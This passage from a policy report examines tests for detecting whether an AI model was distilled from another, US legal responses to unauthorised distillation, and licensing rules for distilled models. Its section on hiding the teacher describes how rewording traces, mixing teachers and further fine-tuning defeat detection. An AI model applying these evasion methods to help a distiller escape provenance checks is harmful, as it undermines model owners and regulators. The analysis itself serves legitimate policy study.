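The method identified the right teacher for all 19 of the controlled students that had learned something from distillation. Without the reference, using only the suspect's raw errors, it identified the teacher for two of the seven Llama students and none of the others. The signal appeared after a student had trained on 32 examples. The method also ranked R1 first among ten candidates for each of seven public models whose developers openly say they distilled R1, including a later version of *s1*. It never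 picked R1 when it had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning traces. Outsiders would therefore need the provider's help to test for a closed teacher like Claude.

Choosing the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the list contains the teacher. To make the second judgment, Rawat and colleagues look at the gap between the top two scores and infer distillation if the gap exceeds a threshold. A threshold tuned on the controlled students was right in 85.5% of controlled cases but in only 15 of 28 cases involving the public models, little better than chance. Retuning it on the public models raised this to 26 of 28.

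The method performed worse with unfamiliar teachers. When the researchers tuned the threshold without one of the three teachers and then removed that teacher from the candidates, the test wrongly named another candidate for five of the 19 students. All the students in these trials were distilled, so the results provide little evidence of how often the test would wrongly implicate a model that was not distilled from any other.

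### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three disputed or unexplained cases, and present the results as preliminary. The clearest case is QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025. Compared with a preview version from November 2024, its outputs had moved closest to those of DeepSeek-R1. Because R1 came out between the two versions, and the preview is a close relative of the final model, this is decent evidence that Alibaba trained QwQ on R1's outputs, as R1's licence allowed.

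For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview scored near the top. The researchers also checked for o1's habit of using unusual typographical characters. They replaced those characters in o1's answers with plain codes and measured how much harder the answers became for a model to predict, relative to its reference. The difference was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students they had distilled from o1, and 0.94 for R1.

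This gives OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek only a little support. The reference was a far smaller and older DeepSeek model, so the measured difference reflects everything DeepSeek changed in between. The difference was also more than ten times that of known o1 students, which suggests that something besides o1 contributed to it. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study.

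A poor reference model can give misleading results, as the test of GPT-OSS shows. The researchers had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, which would suggest that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. The researchers think all of these models may share an influence from o1. Even then, o1 itself could rank low, because OpenAI shows only summaries of its reasoning.

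### Training models for comparison

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, estimate directly how distilled and undistilled models behave. They fine-tuned 50 "shadow" copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers from elsewhere. For each of 500 questions, they recorded how well each group predicted the teacher's reasoning. They then calculated which group a suspect model resembled more on each question and added up the evidence. The two groups overlapped heavily on any single question, but the total separated them completely. The test identified every distilled suspect and flagged no independent one.

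This perfect score comes from favourable conditions. The tester knew the suspect's base model and training recipe, and used questions from the suspect's training data. A provider could get those questions only by identifying the distiller's queries in its own logs. With 50 independent shadows, the smallest possible p-value is one in 51, so the test cannot establish a false-positive rate below about 2%. Reaching 0.1% would take around 1,000 independent shadows, each a fine-tuned copy of what might be a very large model. None of the independent models was trained on a different teacher's reasoning, so the experiment also doesn't show that the test could distinguish a student of Claude from a student of GPT.

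| Test | Access to the suspect | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues | parameters | the secret key and the student's training traces |
| Xu and colleagues | text | the secret key |
| Chang and colleagues | text | the secret key, the teacher's help and questions on the right subject |
| Rawat and colleagues | output probabilities | an earlier version of the suspect, the teacher's full traces and a suspect with only one teacher |
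| Chen and Du | output probabilities or text | access to the teacher, the student's training questions and its recipe |

Access to the suspected model is often the easiest requirement to meet, because many of the accused Chinese companies publish their models' parameters. The company making the accusation normally has the secret key and the full traces.

### Hiding the teacher

Chang and colleagues measured what happens if a distiller has a Qwen model reword the teacher's traces before training. Light rewording left 70% to 100% of students detectable at a 1% false-positive rate. After moderate rewording, the test detected three of 20 students when the watermark depended on the two previous tokens, and none when it depended on one or three. Students trained on reworded traces solved over 77% of school word problems, compared with 68% to 69% for students trained on the original traces.

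The other tests may hold up better, but there is little evidence. Chen and Du's test still flagged students trained on paraphrased reasoning at a looser 5% threshold, though the students' scores fell into the gap between the two groups. Rawat and colleagues did not test rewording, and say their method might identify either the original teacher or the model that did the rewording. When they gave a teacher unusual formatting instructions, the method identified it for only two of four students, or three after they adapted the method.

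Using several teachers dilutes each one's signal. In a set of 1,900 traces, Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 10% or fewer carried the watermark, but identified over 90% of students when three-quarters did. Nobody has shown whether 10% of several million traces would be easier to detect. One benefit of this weakness is that a developer whose web data happens to include some watermarked Claude text is unlikely to fail the test. The tester also has to guess which skills the distiller wanted to copy. The students had learned mathematics, and the same test identified at most 5% of them from their answers about code and 1% from ordinary chat.

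Some kinds of further training can also hide a student's teacher. After reinforcement learning, at least 93% of students were still detectable, but fine-tuning on fresh code and science traces reduced the figure to 1% or 2%. A different test, which used the student's parameters and its original training traces, still detected most of the fine-tuned students, but a tester would seldom have those traces. Commercial developers normally fine-tune on data from many sources, so the detection rate for real products may be closer to 1% or 2% than to 93%.

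None of these experiments trained a second student on the first one's outputs. A watermark would presumably be fainter in the second student, since a student's bias is weaker than its teacher's. In tests that don't use a watermark, two models with a common ancestor can look like teacher and student, as in the GPT-OSS result.

### What a regulator could prove

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 20 of them distilled from a licensed model. A test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 10 of the other 980. The table uses the detection rates that Chang and colleagues measured, which apply when no developer has tried to hide anything.

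| Previous tokens that set the watermark | False-positive rate | Descendants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 1% | 17 | 10 | 36% |
| three | 1% | 13 | 10 | 43% |
| one | 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| three | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 10% |

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. At a 1% false-positive rate, a flag would barely meet that standard, and more than a third of flagged developers would be innocent. A flag could justify asking a developer for its training records, but would hardly justify a penalty. The 0.1% test looks much better, but only if the false-positive rate is really that low for the provider's particular key, and an unlucky key could have a rate high enough to eliminate the advantage. If all 20 developers had moderately reworded their traces, almost every flag would be wrong at either rate.

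The test is far more useful when a regulator already has a suspect. If a provider's account records suggest a 50% chance that a company distilled the provider's model, a positive result from the first test in the table raises the probability to about 99%. Even if the key's actual false-positive rate were 5%, the probability would be about 95%. But the records and the key would both come from the accuser, so the regulator would want to check the records and run the test itself. A positive result would also show only that the developer trained on the teacher's text, not how it got the text, and that could change the legal consequences.

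A negative result proves much less than a positive one, because a model trained on reworded outputs from another model would probably also test negative. A developer would have to open its training records to inspection to show that its model was not a descendant.

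## What have governments done about unauthorised distillation?

American officials have accused Chinese companies of distillation, warned other governments about them and advised American companies on defences. But the United States does not appear to have sanctioned anyone for distilling a model, and the main bill that would encourage such sanctions is still pending in Congress. The harshest recent measure against the accused companies, a rule on renting computing power abroad, applies to them whether or not they distil models.

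### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios sent the White House's memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Just Security lists its four commitments. The administration will tell American AI companies what it knows about distillers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate with each other, work with them on best practices for detecting and countering distillation, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. A memorandum to agencies can't oblige companies to do anything, so the first three commitments depend on the companies' cooperation, and the fourth commits the government only to considering penalties.

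Kratsios named no companies in the memorandum (Defense One, 2026). The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June, a presidential memorandum directed the defence secretary, the director of the NSA and others to work with companies to prevent the theft or copying of advanced models. GovExec (2026) reported that distillation was one of the concerns behind it. The most visible result of this cooperation is probably the agencies' joint advisory of September.

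### What the bill counts as an attack

The main proposal for penalties is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

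- It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train another model.

Investigators could infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its queries, their focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, and how well the activity fits another model's development timeline. Anthropic relied on roughly these signs in February, but heavy use of a coding assistant can also produce several of them.

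Under the bill, training that complies with the owner's terms, or that the owner has expressly authorised, is never an attack, however dangerous the student model might be. The teacher model's owner must also be American and the offender foreign. If Company B in the earlier example were American, the bill would not cover its purchase of 800,000 answers in breach of Company A's terms. If B were French, the bill could apply even though France is not one of its "countries of concern", because any foreign company that carries out such an attack counts as an "entity of concern".

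The definition also depends on querying. A company that bought saved exchanges from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, could argue that it had queried nothing. A company that trained on a distilled model's answers would have a stronger argument, since it had no contact with the original teacher. The bill deals with resellers separately, as "fraudulent account network providers", meaning foreign entities that knowingly provide accounts to customers barred by a model owner's location restrictions. The term excludes services that only help people in restricted countries reach the internet for free expression.

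### The list, the vote and the sanctions

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. In mid-June Huizenga proposed adding it to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The larger bill was probably the annual defence authorisation, which Just Security had mentioned as a possibility. The proposal had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

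Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to identify attackers and resellers. (The April version gave the State Department the lead on this assessment.) Three consequences could follow, one of which involves the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign parties that exporters may not supply with controlled American goods or technology without an export licence. An export licence permits sending something to a particular recipient, so it is different from a licence to train a model.

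| Consequence | Does the government have to act? | Whose conduct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | Yes, once it has identified an attacker | Those who conducted or directed attacks in the past year |
| Entity List review | It must vote, but can vote either way | Attackers and resellers active after the first assessment, and their majority-owned affiliates |
| Freezing property and blocking transactions | No, the president may choose | Any attacker or reseller the government identifies |

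The bill's time limits would exclude much past conduct. Under the June text, the compulsory vote covers only what companies do after the first assessment, so none of the campaigns reported so far would trigger it. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the assessment took the full 180 days, the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 would probably also be too old for the public list. The president could still impose sanctions over them, and Commerce could use its existing listing powers.

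### Arguments over the bill

Just Security argues that private defences alone cannot change the incentives, because Chinese developers gain a lot from distillation and pay very little for it. It also sees value in the official assessment itself, which could establish how much distillation contributed to particular models, depending on what investigators could learn from inside the Chinese companies. It prefers discretionary sanctions to mandatory ones, because a president could then offer to withhold them if a company stops distilling.

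Representative Pat Harrigan's AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing such attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with no penalties for attackers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports Harrigan's argument that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind the United States for "5 to 10% of the spend" and overtake it later, when American companies run short of money. This implies that rivals spend ten to 20 times less. Epoch AI thought a tenfold reduction unlikely, though it was estimating training computation, not total spending.

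Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to pass H.R. 8283 with changes. Meeting any one of the three conditions in the bill's definition is enough, so the government could name a foreign company as an attacker for breaking a provider's terms from an honestly opened account. Maldonado points out that terms often forbid things that pose little or no security risk, and would instead require both account fraud and systematic extraction. The bill's supporters would seem to give up little by accepting this change, because the narrower definition would still cover most of the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

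Another problem with the public list is that much of the evidence would probably come from AI companies that compete with the accused, and the government might keep the rest secret. Maldonado therefore asks for a public summary of the evidence behind each listing. The September advisory is an example of why this would help, since readers could spot its errors about which models trained DeepSeek's R1 only because the agencies had published some details.

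### Has anybody been penalised?

At least two of the eight accused companies are on the Entity List, but not for distillation. Commerce added SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang and Zhipu in January 2025 over AI research that it linked to China's military. Hansen was still calling for listings over distillation in mid-November 2026.

Later that month Commerce added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had reportedly operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, which has been accused of distillation. The listing may well hurt Alibaba, though the stated reason for it was chip diversion.

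American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The US Commerce Department issued the overseas computing rule to address this on 16 November, and the chairman of the House select committee on China welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Since 19 November, the rule has required licences to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips overseas. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters, in the report carried by The Business Times, that losing this access could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

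The rule is unlikely to limit distillation much, because distillation needs relatively little computing power. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would take about 440 hours on one H100 chip, or less than a day on 20. The rule does make it harder to do the pretraining and reinforcement learning that a large model also needs. It could even make distillation more attractive, as a way to get more from scarce computing power.

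In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their computer systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The order protects those agencies but does not require DeepSeek to do anything.

### The House committees' recommendations

The joint report of November 2026 followed a seven-month investigation into how American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, use Chinese open-weight models, and many of its 12 recommendations therefore concern users of these models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists recommendations for an American open-weight programme, a standard for where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

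Two of the report's five groups of recommendations address distillation more directly. One covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences. The other, "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", takes up about one page of a 12-page chapter, which is surprisingly little given how much of China's progress the committees attribute to extraction.

In the foreword, the chairmen of the two committees warn that somebody can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider such derivatives far harder to trace than telecoms equipment. The report recommends an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the AI components in a product, which should help buyers see whether a product contains Kimi or Qwen. The inventory would show which models Kimi or Qwen had been distilled from only if it also covered training data and their developers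 disclosed that data honestly.

### China's threat, and other governments

China's Ministry of Commerce first promised "all necessary measures" on 27 July, after American officials had talked of investigating and sanctioning distillers, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). On 9 September, the day after the agencies' advisory, the ministry said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry didn't specify the countermeasures, and in the same statement it offered to discuss AI with the United States on equal terms.

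The wording gives the US government some reason to prefer chip controls, which it can justify without mentioning distillation. China could conceivably respond by restricting foreign access to its best models. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee write that the Chinese government has reportedly considered this, though they present it as a way to exploit foreign dependence rather than as retaliation. American companies that build on Chinese models would suffer much of the harm.

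Distillers can route requests through almost any country, so American penalties would work better if other governments joined in. Maldonado suggests Britain, Japan, Canada and France as partners. By contrast, existing European law lets the European Commission designate capable models whether or not their developers had permission to distil. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Kimi K3, and those tests didn't depend on permission either.

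### No safety duty on the student

NSTM-4 says that distillation strips away safeguards, but none of the American measures would require anyone to restore them. H.R. 8283 targets the extraction and the entities behind it. A company on the bill's public list could still release distilled models without testing them, and a company with permission from the teacher model's developer could do the same without being listed.

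An Entity List designation restricts what exporters may send to a company, so listing Moonshot would leave K3's parameters online for anyone to download. Blocking sanctions would go further and, according to Just Security, raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, but copies already downloaded would still work. Just Security also cites an analysis which found that other Chinese developers absorb extracted abilities through published techniques and open-weight releases, spread that "entity-based controls cannot easily reach".

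Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill isn't specifically about distillation, but it could cover distilled models. If Congress limited it to models above a compute threshold, as California and New York did with their laws, most distilled models would again be exempt.

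## Could a regulatory licence bind distilled descendants?

A licensing law could directly impose the safety duty that the American measures leave out. It would have to define which distilled descendants of a licensed model (models trained on its outputs, directly or through other models) need their own licence, and give a regulator a way to enforce this. Enforcement is probably feasible for models that identifiable companies train or sell in participating countries. It is much harder for foreign rivals, and close to hopeless for a model that people have already downloaded.

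Legislators could choose from five main rules, separately or in combination:

- The teacher's licensed status, or its training computation, passes to the student.
- A model needs a licence if tests show that it has certain abilities, however its developer trained it.
- The teacher's developer must prevent large-scale extraction as a condition of its own licence.
- Developers must declare which teachers and synthetic data they used.
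- Cloud providers, model-hosting sites and app stores may not offer an unlicensed descendant.

Four cases show how these rules differ. Company A, from the earlier example, holds a licence for a model trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and distils it into a small model for phones. A start-up in the same country fine-tunes its own model on a public dataset of AI outputs, some of which came from A's model. A rival in a country outside the agreement collects answers from A's model through resellers. Thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model distilled from A's.

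| Rule | A's own small model | Start-up with a public dataset | Rival outside the agreement | Student already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status passes to the student | works well | applies, but the start-up may not know | no force in the rival's country | no effect on existing copies |
| Capability test | applies if the model is capable enough | applies if the model is capable enough | applies only if the rival enters a member's market | can identify a danger but not recall copies |
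| Duty on the teacher's developer | no effect | no effect once the answers are public | makes extraction slower and dearer | no effect |
| Declaration of teachers | works well | only as good as the dataset's labels | easy to falsify | a renamed copy loses its declaration |
| Ban on hosting | works well | works if hosts can recognise the model | closes members' markets to the rival | removes the easiest downloads |

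### Passing the teacher's status to the student

New York's short-lived clause gave a student model its teacher's frontier status. The European Commission considered instead adding the teacher's training computation to the student's, but left this out of its counting rules. Under either approach, Company B from the earlier example would need a licence before fine-tuning its model on A's answers, because A's training computation alone is five times the $10^{26}$ threshold.

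The law would have to specify how much of A's text makes a model a descendant. A single answer from A cannot be enough, because so much recent web text comes from chatbots. The law could count A's computation in proportion to A's share of the smaller model's training text. B's 4 billion tokens from A are about 0.03% of its 15 trillion, so they would add only $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and B would remain at about a thirty-fifth of the threshold. A fixed minimum of, say, 100 million tokens looks more sensible, but it would miss the *s1* experiment, which used 1,000 examples, or 10 million tokens even if each were 10,000 tokens long. A minimum low enough to cover that experiment would also cover many student projects.

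The regulator would also have to decide how many generations of distilled models the licence binds. If it binds only the first, a distiller can train a throwaway model on the licensed model's answers and then train its real product on the throwaway's answers. If it binds every generation, the number of descendants keeps growing, and the regulator has to prove long chains of descent using provenance tests that are already unreliable on a single reworded dataset.

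None of this matters much for A's own small model, because A has the training records and can reuse some of the flagship's safety work, so the extra cost should be modest. The start-up is harder to treat fairly. Under strict liability, it could break the law because a stranger mislabelled a dataset. Holding developers liable only if they knew where their data came from seems fairer, but it rewards those who avoid asking.

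The rule could also burden research. Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models to evaluate their watermark test, and a strict version of the rule would have required a licence for each one if the teacher had been licensed. New York's current act exempts accredited colleges in the state that do academic research, as Cooley notes, while California's has no comparable exemption. An exemption like New York's would help a university laboratory but not an independent researcher or a company team doing the same work.

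### Licensing by measured ability

A capability rule avoids the question of descent. The regulator tests for particular abilities, such as building working cyber exploits, and a model that has them needs a licence whether its developer distilled it or trained it from scratch. The start-up is no worse off for having used a public dataset. Europe's power to designate capable models and the classified cyber test in the American framework are early versions of this approach.

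Regulators can't test every model, so they need a way to choose which to test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using training compute as a first filter, then testing the models above the threshold. They would count only pretraining compute, because covering every fine-tuned version would burden a very large number of developers. Later training can improve a model considerably, but they doubt that such a model can "leapfrog" ones pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute.

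This is consistent with Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves severalfold, but probably not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. But the saving on mathematics was far larger, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks has reason to care about narrow abilities. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could lower a threshold by roughly a factor of ten as a buffer against better post-training methods. Lowering the American threshold to $10^{25}$ FLOP would still miss Company B, at $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

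A threshold of $10^{24}$ would cover B, but a run of that size costs only about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Even a draft bill with a $10^{25}$ threshold drew an objection in October from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who complained that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A regulator might do better to choose some models by their number of users and others at random.

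Testing also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. The center could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the center missed a deadline, so the institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as the center had capacity. That framework concerns roughly five frontier developers, and adding every capable student model would multiply the work.

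Capability tests, like Europe's designations, also need a finished model, so the rule suits a licence to release a model better than a licence to train one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would also prefer to limit training by ability, but their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits it by computation instead, as existing laws do.

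A model might also pass the test and then gain a dangerous ability after training on a few thousand reasoning traces. Heim and Koessler say that evaluators should fine-tune a model when testing it, to bring out its full abilities. For an open-weight model, that arguably means distilling from the best teacher models on sale, and doing so again when better ones appear. This would be expensive, but evaluators who skipped it could badly underestimate what people will do with the model.

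The burden on researchers depends mostly on when the duty begins. The European Commission notes that the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A similar exclusion would protect most experiments until researchers published their models' parameters so that others could check the results.

### Making the licensee guard its model

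A regulator has more power over the licensee than over anyone else involved, because the licensee has assets in its jurisdiction and a licence to lose. The licence could require the licensee to check users' identities, hide reasoning traces and monitor bulk use. The regulator could also hire testers to find out how many traces they could extract before the licensee noticed.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes something much weaker. It recommends that frontier developers have channels for reporting distillation attacks to a designated agency, and separately that the government have the power to stop or discourage the release of models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A reporting duty without inspections could discourage companies from looking for extraction, since those that detect less have less to report.

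Of the five rules, only this one would hinder the outside rival while it was still collecting data. Anthropic has reportedly cut what distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, which suggests that the rule could make a substantial difference. But the remainder may still be enough to train a student model, so it would be unreasonable to revoke a licence after any successful extraction. The law could instead require specified precautions, and an investigation when the amount extracted exceeds some threshold. The condition would have to apply to every licensee, because distillers move to whichever strong model has the weakest defences.

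Developers of open-weight models could not comply, since they have no customer traffic to monitor once they publish the parameters. In practice, the condition would stop licensees from publishing their models. That may be justified for the most dangerous models, but legislators should decide it openly, not through a clause about account security.

The rule would also give incumbents an official reason to turn away competitors. A regulator could limit this by requiring protection only for dangerous abilities, which a company distilling a model to summarise hospital notes does not need. Researchers who study models in bulk, or who need full reasoning traces, would lose access unless the licence also required the licensed developer to give vetted outsiders access.

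### Declaring the teachers

A declaration rule would require a developer to list the models whose outputs it used, roughly how much it used and how it obtained them. A false declaration could be an offence. Prosecutors might find this offence easier to prove than unauthorised distillation, because they would only need to show that the developer knowingly left out a teacher model.

Europe has the beginnings of such a rule, because providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The open-source exemptions that the European Commission describes do not cover this summary. The Commission's template for it includes questions about whether providers had synthetic data made for training and which models on the market produced it. However, a company that fine-tunes another company's model seldom counts as a provider, so DeepSeek would probably not have had to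 publish a summary for its distilled Qwen models.

Scher and colleagues go much further, proposing that before any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, a developer must give an international body all its training code and supervised access to all its data. Inspectors could then themselves check for a teacher model's outputs, though even they might not recognise text that a second model had reworded.

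The start-up in the example can name its dataset but may not know which models wrote it. The outside rival can lie, and a regulator that can't inspect its records will have trouble disproving the declaration. Honest developers also have a reason to leave things out, because naming Claude as a teacher may mean admitting a breach of Anthropic's terms. A regulator that wanted candid answers might have to keep them confidential from the teacher's owner. Europe's summaries are public, so they don't offer that confidentiality.

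Declaring their teacher models would take researchers little effort, since they usually name them in their papers already. That is how Reuters found so many examples of Chinese distillation. A short form would be enough for most researchers.

### Keeping descendants off the market

There are far fewer large hosts than developers, so a regulator could supervise the hosts more easily. Heim and Koessler similarly defend customer-identity checks by large computing providers because the rule would affect only a handful of companies. A hosting ban also gives the outside rival a reason to cooperate, since the rival may ignore another country's law on training but will probably want that country's customers.

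Hosts would need a way to recognise an unlicensed descendant. A list of digital fingerprints would identify exact copies, but changing a single parameter produces a new fingerprint. A host could demand a declaration with each upload, but declarations would have all the weaknesses just described. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, had 8 million users by April 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. A site of that size might respond to the risk of fines by removing anything of uncertain origin. Hobbyists and researchers would lose the most, and a researcher studying a banned model would need to get it from a lawful archive.

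Once people have downloaded a student model, banning it would make new copies harder to obtain and discourage companies from building on it openly, but existing copies would keep working. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee recall that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. Private copies of a model would be harder to find than that equipment.

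A legislature that wanted the most effect with the least unintended harm would probably license models by capability, use declarations to help decide which models to test, and ban hosts from offering models that lack a required licence. Duties on the licensee would slow outside rivals trying to distil its model. Inherited status seems worthwhile only for a licensee's own smaller models, because nobody has to prove their descent.

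### What published proposals would do about distillation

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Neither its articles nor their commentary mentions distillation, but these limits would affect it a good deal. For example, Company B could not train its $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP model.

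But B could download an existing open-weight model. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using parameters that are already public. For models that predate the treaty, the draft bans further training above $10^{23}$ FLOP and leaves further training below $10^{22}$ FLOP free of oversight. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek used $7.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to fine-tune its largest Qwen student. A developer could fine-tune the same model on about 51 billion tokens of a teacher's answers before needing approval, more than twice as many as Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

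This gap would matter less under the draft than in a licensing system. The draft would halt large training runs, so teacher models would mostly stop improving, and distillation would spread existing abilities without creating much stronger ones. In a licensing system, the licensed teacher models would keep improving.

The draft contains provisions that its administrators could use against distillation. Runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the definition of a technique includes ways of generating data. The draft also restricts research that would dramatically reduce the computation needed for systems approaching superintelligence, which might include research on better distillation. Its commentary suggests that members could bar non-members from using AI models through APIs. This would be a blunt defence against the outside rival, though the rival could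 still try to get access through a reseller.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He names five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors without human direction), and pacing of the frontier. None is specifically about distillation, even though Anthropic has published more about the problem than any other company.

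A plan like this could make distillation more important. If the leading developers slow down and distillers don't, the distillers have more time to catch up with each teacher model. Amodei's earlier essay, which the new one summarises, paired domestic pacing with coordination with China and continued export controls, either of which might reduce this effect. Testing requirements would cover a capable student model only if legislators didn't limit them to developers with high spending or compute use.

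### Nuclear material and what it produces

Nuclear law has long imposed obligations that follow a product. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not supply certain equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act extends American conditions to material "produced through the use of" what the United States supplies. If an American company sells a reactor and the buyer fuels it with uranium from elsewhere, the conditions still apply to the plutonium that forms in the reactor.

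The act also attaches conditions to what recipients make with transferred knowledge. If the United States transfers sensitive nuclear technology, the conditions cover plants the recipient builds with it and special nuclear material the recipient produces with it. A licence that covered student models trained on a licensed teacher model's answers would rest on much the same idea.

What makes the nuclear rules enforceable is that inspectors can measure the product. For each site, they compare the records with what is physically there:

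$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". $PB$ is the stock at the beginning of the period, $X$ is the amount received or produced, $Y$ is the amount removed or used up, and $PE$ is the stock that inspectors measure at the end. If a site starts with 100 kg of plutonium, gains 20 kg and sends away 30 kg, it should have 90 kg. If inspectors find 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA's benchmark for the amount of plutonium that could be enough for a bomb is 8 kg.

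Copying text leaves no shortage to find, because A still has all its answers after a distiller copies 800,000 of them. At about four bytes per token, those answers would take up some 16 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. The IAEA, by contrast, watches over 700 declared facilities, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

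Nuclear law also has rules for mixtures, but they would not work for distilled models. Supplier countries can apply their conditions to a proportionate share of mixed material, and IAEA safeguards can end when material is too diluted to recover. There is no way to attribute 3% of a student's parameters to A. Dilution is also a less reliable test for models, because a few well-chosen traces may change a model more than a much larger number of ordinary ones.

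Finally, the recipient's government has agreed to the safeguards, usually because it wants the supplies. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew from it. The outside rival in the example has made no such agreement, and it already has the licensed model's answers.

Scher and colleagues instead apply the nuclear model to AI chips, which suit it better because inspectors can count them and put them in monitored buildings. Monitoring chips helps less with distillation, because DeepSeek's fine-tuning would, by the earlier estimate, take a little over a day on 16 H100s, the largest group of those chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

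### Foreign products of American technology

The US can apply its foreign direct product rule without another government's consent. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an item made abroad can require an American export licence if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule to stop foreign factories from making certain chips for Huawei, even if the chips had no American parts.

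Commerce might try to write a similar rule for a foreign model trained on the answers of a licensed American one. The existing definition may not cover such a model, because it limits a direct product to the "immediate product" of using the technology or software. A distiller uses the American model to write text, then uses that text, along with its own code and chips, to make a student. The immediate product seems to be the text, with the student a step further away. It might be easier to argue that the student is a direct product if the American model graded its attempts during training. The regulations also generally exclude technology and software that is already public, so they probably wouldn't cover the start-up's dataset or the downloaded student.

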